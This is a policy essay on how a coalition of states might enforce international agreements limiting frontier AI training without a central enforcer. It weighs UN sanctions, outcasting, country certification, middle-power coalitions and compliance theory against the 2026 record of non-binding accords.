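# Collective enforcement of AI agreements without a central authority

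## Why AI agreements would have to be enforced by their members

Collective enforcement means that the members of an agreement penalise any member that breaks it, because no court or police force has the power to do so. Most agreements between states depend on it to some degree. An agreement to limit AI would depend on it almost entirely, because the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, are among the hardest for any outside body to compel.

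Suppose that thirty states have joined a treaty that bans training an AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI). Inspectors visit a data centre in one member state. They check the operator's register of what each chip has been doing, re-run a sample of the declared jobs, and find that the declared jobs cannot explain months of work by tens of thousands of chips. Two engineers then admit that this work went into a training run far over the limit. The inspectors circulate their report, and nobody seriously disputes it. The treaty has no police, so any response has to come from the member states.

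The case has a rule (the limit on compute) and a means of detection (the inspectors), but so far it has no enforcement, meaning something that leaves the violator worse off because of the violation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how Washington and Beijing might check on each other, using methods much like those in the case: chip counts, cameras, activity registers, and partial re-running of workloads in a data centre that both sides trust. They judged that states could probably verify many agreements given enough political will, though most of the methods still needed years of research. They left enforcement out of their study, which is a reasonable limit and doesn't show that the wider literature neglects it. But they wanted verification because some governments may see a strategic benefit in cheating, and a government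 that sees such a benefit will still see it after inspectors catch it, unless getting caught leaves it worse off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, treat the capacity to enforce limits on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) as something the world has yet to build.

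If inspectors correctly found that a state had broken an AI agreement, the obvious body to act would be the United Nations Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can find that a situation threatens the peace, then require all UN members to cut trade, finance or communications with the offender, or authorise force. But such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. If the forbidden training run took place in the United States or China, the Council could impose nothing without the offender's consent. A veto would probably protect a permanent member's close ally too.

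The Security Council can enforce rules against weaker states. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, with the United States and China both voting in favour. When the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a state in breach, it can withdraw the agency's own help and suspend the state's membership rights, but it reports the case to the Council for anything heavier. An AI inspectorate on the same model would also depend on the Council for heavier penalties, and the Council is least able to act against the states most capable of carrying out a forbidden training run.

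An international court would also have difficulty enforcing an AI agreement. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a case between states only if both have consented, through a treaty clause, an agreement to submit the particular dispute, or a general declaration made in advance. China has no general declaration in force. The United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for armed rebels. The Court held that it had jurisdiction, and in 1986 it found against the United States. The UN Charter allows a state to go to the Security Council when its opponent ignores a ruling, but when Nicaragua did so, the United States vetoed the resolution. States could, and perhaps should, write the Court's jurisdiction into an AI treaty, but a permanent member of the Council could still veto any resolution to enforce a judgment.

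Ordinary treaty law lets the other members respond to a breach without permission from the UN Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they may suspend a treaty that one member has seriously breached if they all agree. Where one member's breach changes every member's position, as it does in disarmament, any other member may suspend the treaty on its own account. But suspending an AI agreement would respond to a forbidden training run by freeing the other states to carry out their own. That might deter a government that fears a race, but it would do little to deter one that broke the rule because it expected to win.

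What remains is for a group of members, a coalition, to make the violation expensive. The states that impose the cost are the senders, the state that bears it is the target, and the cost is a sanction if the senders impose it in response to the target's conduct and lift it when the conduct stops. Short of force, the coalition has roughly four instruments:

- Export controls forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or technology abroad, which for AI means above all advanced chips and the machines that make them.
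- Import restrictions close the senders' markets, by tariff or outright ban, to some of what the target sells.
- Financial sanctions freeze the target's assets and shut its banks out of the senders' payment systems.
- Exclusion takes away membership, voting rights or access to shared resources, and publicly marks the state as a violator.

Each of these measures also hurts the countries that impose it. A country that stops selling chips to the target loses the sales, so members may fail an agreement by not punishing violators as well as by breaking its rules. Suppose five people share a kitchen and agree that everyone washes up after cooking. One of them enjoys the clean kitchen but leaves his pans in the sink. He is a first-order free-rider, who benefits from the agreement while breaking its rules. Another washes all her own pans but doesn't confront him, because the row would be unpleasant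 and she assumes somebody else will do it. She is a second-order free-rider, who keeps the rules but leaves others to punish those who break them. If the other three reason as she does, his pans stay in the sink, even though four of the five people wash up after themselves. A state could likewise honour every limit in an AI treaty and go on trading with the violator.

### Where things stand in late 2026

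As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement to limit frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training runs. Treaties against superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) exist only as drafts. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, for more than a decade, yet a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among other military powers, for blocking stronger language.

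Between September and December, governments and companies produced a series of statements, accords and dialogues. These differ much more in who signed them than in what happens to a signatory that breaks its commitments.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with endorsements from 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa (Hindustan Times, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. Neither did India, South Korea or Japan, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026). The signatories want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators proper access. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU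 and other nations in call for control* lists its tasks as setting standards, enabling verification, and convening states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The list does not include punishing violations. Nobody has yet set the thresholds, the Call is not binding, and a government that endorsed it and then did nothing would face no penalty.

France, which was absent in September, led its own declaration on 9 November, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News, however, included Japan among the first endorsers, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gave seven companies. Neither the United States nor China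 signed, nor did Google or Meta. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong. These promises are more concrete than anything in the September text. But the declaration sets no penalties, so a company that refused testing would face only bad publicity under it. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué contained neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, though he had no objection to the content.

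The United States and China both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members held their leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. China chaired it, and observers had expected AI regulation to be one of its main themes. On that subject, the "Shenzhen Outlook" that the leaders adopted only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro* (2026). The leaders also endorsed a separate statement on emerging technologies and employment. Members had already agreed a statement on AI at a forum in July, which APEC (2026) summarised as encouraging cooperation on secure development, responsible adoption, innovation and wide participation. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) described the framework as voluntary, non-binding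 and consensus-based, so it contains few, if any, promises that members could break. US opposition to regulation is almost certainly the reason. Donald Trump told the other leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

The Trump administration's own AI agreement is domestic. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The companies are within reach of US law, so a central authority exists, but the accord does not draw on its powers. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire by a writer whose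 team had negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment, examines the accord's wording. It notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and that the word "will" appears only where they undertake to meet regularly.

The accord has become slightly firmer since. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An internal team and an external auditor are due by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An independent board committee that will review compliance also aims to hold its first meeting by 31 January. Auditors and committees are again ways to detect violations, and the White House announced no penalty for a company that misses a date or fails an audit.

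Any serious limit on AI would depend on the United States and China. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which incidents this covered and how much each side would have to disclose. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That aim is modest and probably useful, but none of these measures limits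 what either country may build. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The nearest thing to a rule came out of Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase deserves some caution because it does not appear in the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained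 how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it. If one side broke it, the other could protest, leave the dialogue, or retaliate in any of the ways already open to it.

The United States was using one of those ways that same week, for other reasons. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. The day before that, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. The chip limits are severe export controls, but they are not yet a sanction for breaking an AI agreement. No one presented them as a response to a broken promise about AI, and China could not have avoided them by keeping its word on military AI. It also has no assurance that keeping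 its word will get them lifted.

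## The case that a coalition can enforce by cutting violators off

The American chip limits on China show that one state can deny another something it badly wants without using force. Some lawyers and AI researchers think a group of states could use the same power to enforce an agreement, by cutting off a member that breaks the rules until it complies. States already enforce a good deal of international law this way.

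Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) make the legal argument in *Outcasting*. They were answering critics who say that international law isn't real law because nobody can enforce it against a state, least of all a superpower. They argued that these critics treat the modern state as the model for all law. In a modern state, the legal system's own officials enforce the rules by using or threatening physical force. For example, if you park in front of a fire hydrant, you must pay a fine, and if you don't pay, an official can take your car away. At some point in this process, a person acting for the state may use force.

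Hathaway and Shapiro accepted, for the sake of argument, that law needs enforcement, but they denied that the enforcers must be officials or the penalty physical. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, so when a court declared a man an outlaw, other Icelanders had to enforce the judgment. The medieval Church excommunicated people, which shut them out of the sacraments and, in serious cases, out of ordinary dealings with other Christians. Excommunication is an example of what Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting, "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". International bodies typically have no officers of their own, so they leave enforcement to their member states, which shut the violator out of something it values.

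The short version of *Outcasting* (2011), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as its example. The WTO cannot fine anyone or send in police. When a panel finds that a member has broken the trade rules, and the member doesn't change its policy in time, the WTO can allow the complaining state to withdraw trade benefits from the violator. Usually this means raising tariffs on the violator's goods, roughly in line with the harm done.

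Brazil used this procedure against the United States over cotton subsidies. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, and in 2010 it published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs. The United States then agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute. A smaller economy had won a real concession from a superpower, but for several years that concession was money, while much of the subsidy programme continued. Members of an AI agreement could hardly accept the same bargain, because a payment would not protect them from a dangerous system that someone kept building.

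The United States also showed that a powerful member can weaken the procedure itself. It blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few judges left to hear a case. A state that lost before a panel could then appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

Hathaway and Shapiro compared eight forms of outcasting and explained the differences among these forms as answers to practical problems. Two of these problems would arise in any AI agreement. First, shutting out a violator also harms the states that do it, and Hathaway and Shapiro's answer is to make it mandatory. Second, some agreements produce a benefit that nobody can withhold. If thirty states refrain from training dangerous systems, a violator also becomes safer. The members then have to withhold something unrelated to the broken rule, which lawyers call a cross-countermeasure.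 For an AI agreement, the obvious things to withhold are chips and access to markets.

They also describe the method's limits. Outcasting works only where cooperation brings benefits that others can take away, and it favours powerful states over weak ones. Because it is nonviolent, it cannot physically stop a state that is willing to bear the exclusion. Their main aim was to show that outcasting counts as law enforcement, and I think they succeed, but that doesn't show it is strong enough to stop a superpower.

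### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a regime that relies on outcasting, though they don't use the word. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual AI systems. Each country's regulator would apply agreed minimum standards to the companies on its territory, and the organization would check that the regulator was doing its job. Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries that do it badly. Having national regulators inspect companies would also make it harder for foreign governments to steal a laboratory's secrets under cover of inspecting it.

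A country would want the certificate because it would need one to trade freely. Certified countries would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. In the hypothetical treaty case, a state's data centre hid a forbidden training run. If that state lost its certificate, its AI companies would lose many of their foreign customers and perhaps their supply of new chips.

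Trager and colleagues also suggested that, after some lead time, countries should have to write these trade bans into their own law to keep their certificates. This is probably the cleverest part of the design. Normally each government is tempted to be a second-order free-rider and leave the punishing to others. Under this rule, a government that wanted to keep trading with the violator would have to repeal or ignore its own law, and would then risk losing its certificate and its access to markets. Governments usually have to act together to enforce an agreement, but Trager and colleagues pointed out that under this rule they would have to act together to get out of enforcing it.

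The threat of losing certification would work well against one member reluctant to cut off a violator, but less well against ten. Suppose the United States lost its certificate and half the members kept trading with it. The organization would have to expel them all or overlook the breach. If it expelled them, only the states that would have enforced the rules anyway would remain. Trager and colleagues wanted a board that balanced states with leading AI industries against states without them, and that kept members from using the organization for political ends. A good board might reach fair decisions, but it couldn't make them easy to carry out.

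The proposal also leaves out military AI and anything else a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought that military arms control would take longer. That was a reasonable way to start, but it leaves a large gap, because a government that wanted to do a forbidden training run could move it to the defence ministry. National laws have the same gap. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security use, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exceptions across the countries it covered.

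### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Trager and colleagues thought that a small group might have to begin and let others join later. The proposals for a treaty against superintelligence differ on whether that group must include the United States and China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on both. Its members would stop work towards superintelligence, and only members could own or operate the chips that might lead to it. MIRI says members would also ban AI services from non-member countries and deny those countries chips and the machines that make them. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. MIRI expects the United States and China to join early, because they lead in research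 and compute. It also warns that if only the leading country halted, the country in second place would most likely catch up and continue.

Amadori and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, started from the opposite assumption. They drafted an agreement for middle powers, meaning states that can neither seriously compete in a race to superintelligence nor make a superpower stop. Such a state may feel that its only choice is to side with one superpower and hope that, if it wins, it will respect the state's sovereignty. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". The state loses the bet if the superpower does not respect its sovereignty or builds a system that nobody can control. They therefore argue that most middle powers would do better to join together and stop everyone from racing.

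The members would accept checks on their own AI work under a system like the one in MIRI's draft. They would impose broad export controls on AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Treating outsiders worse than members has precedents. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with states that haven't joined. The penalties would rise in steps as a state went further with forbidden research, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases the members would claim a right of self-defence.

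The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% each of the world's GDP and population. Until then, a government could sign to show it was willing to take part, without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too small to matter. Amadori and colleagues consider the threshold high enough for the coalition to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one.

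The population half of the threshold may be harder to meet than it looks. By rough 2024 figures at market exchange rates, the European Union has about 18% of world GDP but less than 6% of the world's people. If Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia joined it, the group would have around 30% of GDP but still less than 10% of the people. To meet the threshold, the group would need some 870 million more people, which is more than the combined population of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The EU and India could just about pass both tests on their own, but India did not endorse even the non-binding call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, so its membership is far from certain.

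Under the agreement, members would decide in advance which kinds of research trigger which penalties, and all of them would respond at once when a state did that research. Outsiders would then know which research would be penalized. Acting together should also spread the retaliation. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chip-making machines to the United States, Washington could aim all its tariffs at the Netherlands. If forty states acted on the same day, Washington would have to choose a few to punish or retaliate against all of them, which would hurt many more American importers and exporters.

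Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow, because each new member increases both the benefits of joining and the losses from staying out. They think this could eventually change how the superpowers treat each other. Suppose the coalition included most of Europe and the chip-making economies of Asia, and was withholding chips and markets from both the United States and China. If the United States joined, it would have to stop its own race to superintelligence, but China would then face the coalition and the United States together. China could do the same to the United States, so each would have reason to fear that the other would join first and leave it isolated.

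This is the boldest claim in the proposal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper on rival superpowers, gives it some support. It finds that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. A coalition of middle powers would still have to bring about those conditions. The offer is also much more attractive to the superpower that is behind, because the leader would have to give up a race it expects to win, accept parity, and open its data centres to inspection.

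### What the argument needs

These proposals can work only if the target needs what the coalition withholds, the coalition acts early enough, and its members stay in.

The coalition's supporters have strong evidence for the first point. MIRI describes a very narrow supply chain for AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses ASML as its example of how a middle power can gain influence by dominating one part of the AI supply chain. In principle, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop nearly all new advanced chips from reaching anyone, including the Americans.

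Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so cutting it off would be an enormous risk for them. A superpower would also keep the chips it already had. MIRI expects the stock outside a coalition to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but only gradually. A government that expected to reach superintelligence in two years might not care much about its chip supply in five years.

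Amadori and colleagues, who advocate the coalition, think diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough if the coalition forms early. But they think that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent victory, and then even complete isolation could fail. Their proposal therefore includes the right of self-defence.

A coalition that acts early would have to form while many governments still doubted that they needed it. This is difficult because governments accept heavy burdens when they are convinced of a danger, and the evidence about superintelligence may come late. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and suggests that belief in the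 dangers of AI is weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that the uncertainty about superintelligence may clear up only after relations between states have broken down or somebody has built a system that nobody can control.

The coalition's members would then have to stay in, perhaps for decades. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes from this that export-control regimes tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. It also notes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from reaching the Soviets. An AI coalition would also be tempted to expand its list of banned goods, because the chips and software that matter for dangerous AI change quickly.

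MIRI's *The Coalition* is more hopeful. It compares an agreement against superintelligence to the defensive alliances that rivals, and even countries at war with each other, have formed against a common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union allied against Germany despite deep mutual distrust. The comparison is partly fair, but Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, while members of an AI coalition would make sacrifices to avoid a danger that many of their voters might consider science fiction.

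The most serious objection, which a critic raised with Amadori and colleagues soon after they published their plan, is that the United States can press governments one at a time and make it attractive for each of them to leave early. Acting in unison doesn't prevent this, because Washington can still choose which members to pressure. It could threaten one with tariffs and offer another cheap access to its best AI systems.

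*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recounts that the United States has already threatened tariffs against any country that refused to withdraw its tax on digital services. These taxes fall mostly on American technology companies. Canada agreed to drop its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the issue. The paper argues that a tax imposed jointly by a coalition would be much harder to veto than separate national ones, and points out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

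The EU example is weaker than it looks. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht notes that the EU has delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times, and he doubts that it will enforce the rules on the most advanced systems if they become a real burden to American companies. He credits Amadori and colleagues with being honest about what their plan would take, but considers it an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection".

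Washington could offer those rewards to the countries whose help the coalition would need most. Forethought, a research group that expects American companies to develop superintelligence, advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China, and to use America's need for them as leverage. Some proposals for greater independence also involve the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another, but partly within American-led initiatives such as Pax Silica. A government that controls a chokepoint could use it to restrain Washington or trade its cooperation for rewards, and trading would be much safer in the short run.

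One of the plan's authors agreed that the objection was a good one, said they hadn't had time to deal with it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties would discourage departures but also make governments more reluctant to join, and the remaining members would have to bear the burden of punishing a former partner as well as the original violator.

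The author's main answer was that the coalition needs governments that really believe in the danger. A government that joined for shallower reasons might be easy to bribe or frighten away. A government would be much harder to tempt if its leaders thought that, even in the best case, superintelligence would leave their country permanently under United States control.

I find this plausible, and it would explain why states have kept to burdensome alliances in wartime. But there is little evidence so far that any government believes it that strongly. Canada supported both of the international declarations on AI safety in autumn 2026, and neither required it to give up any trade. Its retreat over the digital tax suggests it might not hold out for long if supporting them became expensive.

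## The case that outside sanctions cannot bind the strongest states

Even if every member imposed sanctions, a coalition might be too weak to make a superpower keep an AI agreement. Supporters of sanctions could answer that moderate penalties may be enough, because states keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without being punished. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this record is weak evidence about demanding treaties, because states choose which treaties to sign.

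High compliance with treaties may only mean that the treaties asked for little. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" illustrates this with a school board member who wants to show that orchestra rehearsals waste money. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, and about the same number, so she concludes that rehearsing doesn't help. But she counted only the mistakes, and an orchestra with little time to rehearse will pick easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments similarly choose treaties they can keep, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break.

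Downs and colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Some famous agreements were shallow by this test. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range land missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had started. SALT II allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, roughly in line with existing plans. Countries made most of their early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, though its later amendments required much larger cuts.

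A deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment, because the temptation to break it grows faster than the benefit of keeping it. Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Each could gain for a while by keeping its tariff high while the other cut, so each threatens to return to high tariffs for a set time if the other cheats. To support a cut of 5 percent, the threatened punishment has to last two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the treaty forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. Any deeper cut fails, because each country would gain more by cheating than it could lose.

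A punishment therefore has to match what the violator gains, regardless of how much the violation harms others. WTO retaliation is instead scaled to the harm, so a country that gains much more from breaking a rule than its partner loses can accept the retaliation and continue the violation.

States sometimes cheat deliberately when treaties ask for a lot. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the main naval powers, and a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one later exceeded their announced sizes by about 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about. The strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem of how to respond to known violations in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?"

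The evidence is mixed. Two treaties from the end of the Cold War seem deep, though neither provided for punishment. One abolished medium-range missiles, and the other cut long-range nuclear warheads by some 40 percent. Downs and colleagues suspected that the treaties were less deep than they seem, because the Soviet system that would have kept those weapons soon collapsed. The United States later accused Russia of violating the missile treaty and withdrew in 2019, which left both countries free to build medium-range missiles again.

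An agreement that stopped a leading AI programme would require about as much of states as a treaty can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that many to train a model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, and 50 to 100 existing models were over the limit. States would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites open to inspection.

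A treaty limiting AI training would require American and Chinese companies to give up work they already do, and their governments to give up whatever military lead they hoped to gain from it. Most other countries would find the treaty easy to keep, because nobody there was going to train a model it covered. Ninety-eight of a hundred signatories could comply perfectly without showing whether the treaty could bind the United States or China. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about human involvement in military operations probably also asks little of either country, since neither government has announced plans to do without human involvement. If both kept to it for ten years, that would be welcome, but it would be poor evidence that either would keep a limit on training.

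Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement was decentralized, without perfectly coordinated action by every member. They did not claim that a coalition must fail against a superpower. In their tariff model, the worst punishment is losing the treaty, so a coalition that also withheld chips and markets could support a deeper agreement. To conclude that sanctions cannot bind a superpower, one must also assume that other states cannot make it lose as much as it hopes to gain from a breach. People who accept that assumption, or who distrust sanctions for other reasons, have looked for other ways to hold the strongest states to their agreements.

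### Treating a breach as a problem to solve

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) presumed that states generally try to keep their treaties, but admitted that nobody could prove this by counting cases. For example, Iraq had invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it is hard to turn that record into a rate of compliance.

They gave practical reasons for the presumption. Governments have little time to reconsider every promise, so officials follow the established rule unless something important changes, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade everyone else. States also help to write the treaties they join. American arms negotiators had to satisfy the State and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies and several other bodies before they could propose a position, and this process dealt with many of the objections that might later have led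 to a breach.

The "managerial school", as Downs and colleagues named this group of scholars, mostly blames treaty violations on unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or economic and social changes outside the government's control. Its members recommend better dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions cost too much, were hard to organise and might not work. Elsewhere they added that sanctions mostly succeed against poor or politically weak countries, which makes them suspect as a way to enforce treaties on everyone.

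Much of this fits AI. Suppose a company trains a model just under the limit, then puts it through several small further rounds of training. Its engineers might honestly believe that each round counts separately, while an inspector adds them together. A government might have signed in good faith but lack people who can check a register of chips. Cutting these countries off would be unfair and would make others reluctant to report their own mistakes. MIRI's draft gives a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. This is management much as Chayes and Chayes understood it, and it would probably settle most disputes under an AI treaty.

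It would do little about a government that deliberately hid a forbidden training run. Chayes and Chayes accepted that such violations happen occasionally, but they judged a treaty by whether overall compliance was acceptable, without demanding strict compliance from everyone. That standard makes sense for pollution, where one cheat among fifty does limited damage. It makes much less sense for superintelligence if MIRI is right that a single success anywhere would endanger everybody.

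The managerial school's better reply is that frequent cheating usually points to a bad bargain. Chayes and Chayes wrote that if enforcement problems are endemic, the treaty probably failed to reflect its members' interests. The other members could then offer to rewrite it, for instance by leaving more room for medical or scientific models. A government that wanted those models might accept, but one that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals would have no reason to. A concession made after it had cheated would also encourage others to cheat.

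### Whether a superpower would want to cheat

Perhaps the strongest states would prefer to keep the agreement once they understood what breaking it involved. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) granted both assumptions and argued that they make racing disastrous for the racer.

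A rival that believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent for good has a strong reason to attack the data centres first, with cyberweapons or missiles. If nobody attacks, the winner has to control a hurriedly built system that is stronger than the armed forces of every great power. If the winner does control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so if the United States won, its own democracy could end.

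Katzke and Futerman therefore rejected the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. They compared the race to a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs, with state A's number first in each pair and higher numbers better:

| | B holds back | B races |
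|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Holding back together and racing together are therefore both stable, and the states need only enough trust to reach the better outcome, in which both hold back.

With these payoffs, neither state needs much assurance that the other will hold back. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman concluded that inspections could be far from perfect and that states would be unlikely to need enforcement. They thought the fear of war might be enough once political leaders understood the danger.

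The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning the race alone. A government that trusts its engineers to control the system and its constitution to survive might value that win at 12. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the states are in therefore depends on what their leaders believe about the dangers.

Governments' beliefs about an AI race look mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race would be profoundly dangerous and judge that China does not yet appear bent on one. But they quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is roughly what a player who saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma would say. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise,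 so two governments could disagree about who was ahead.

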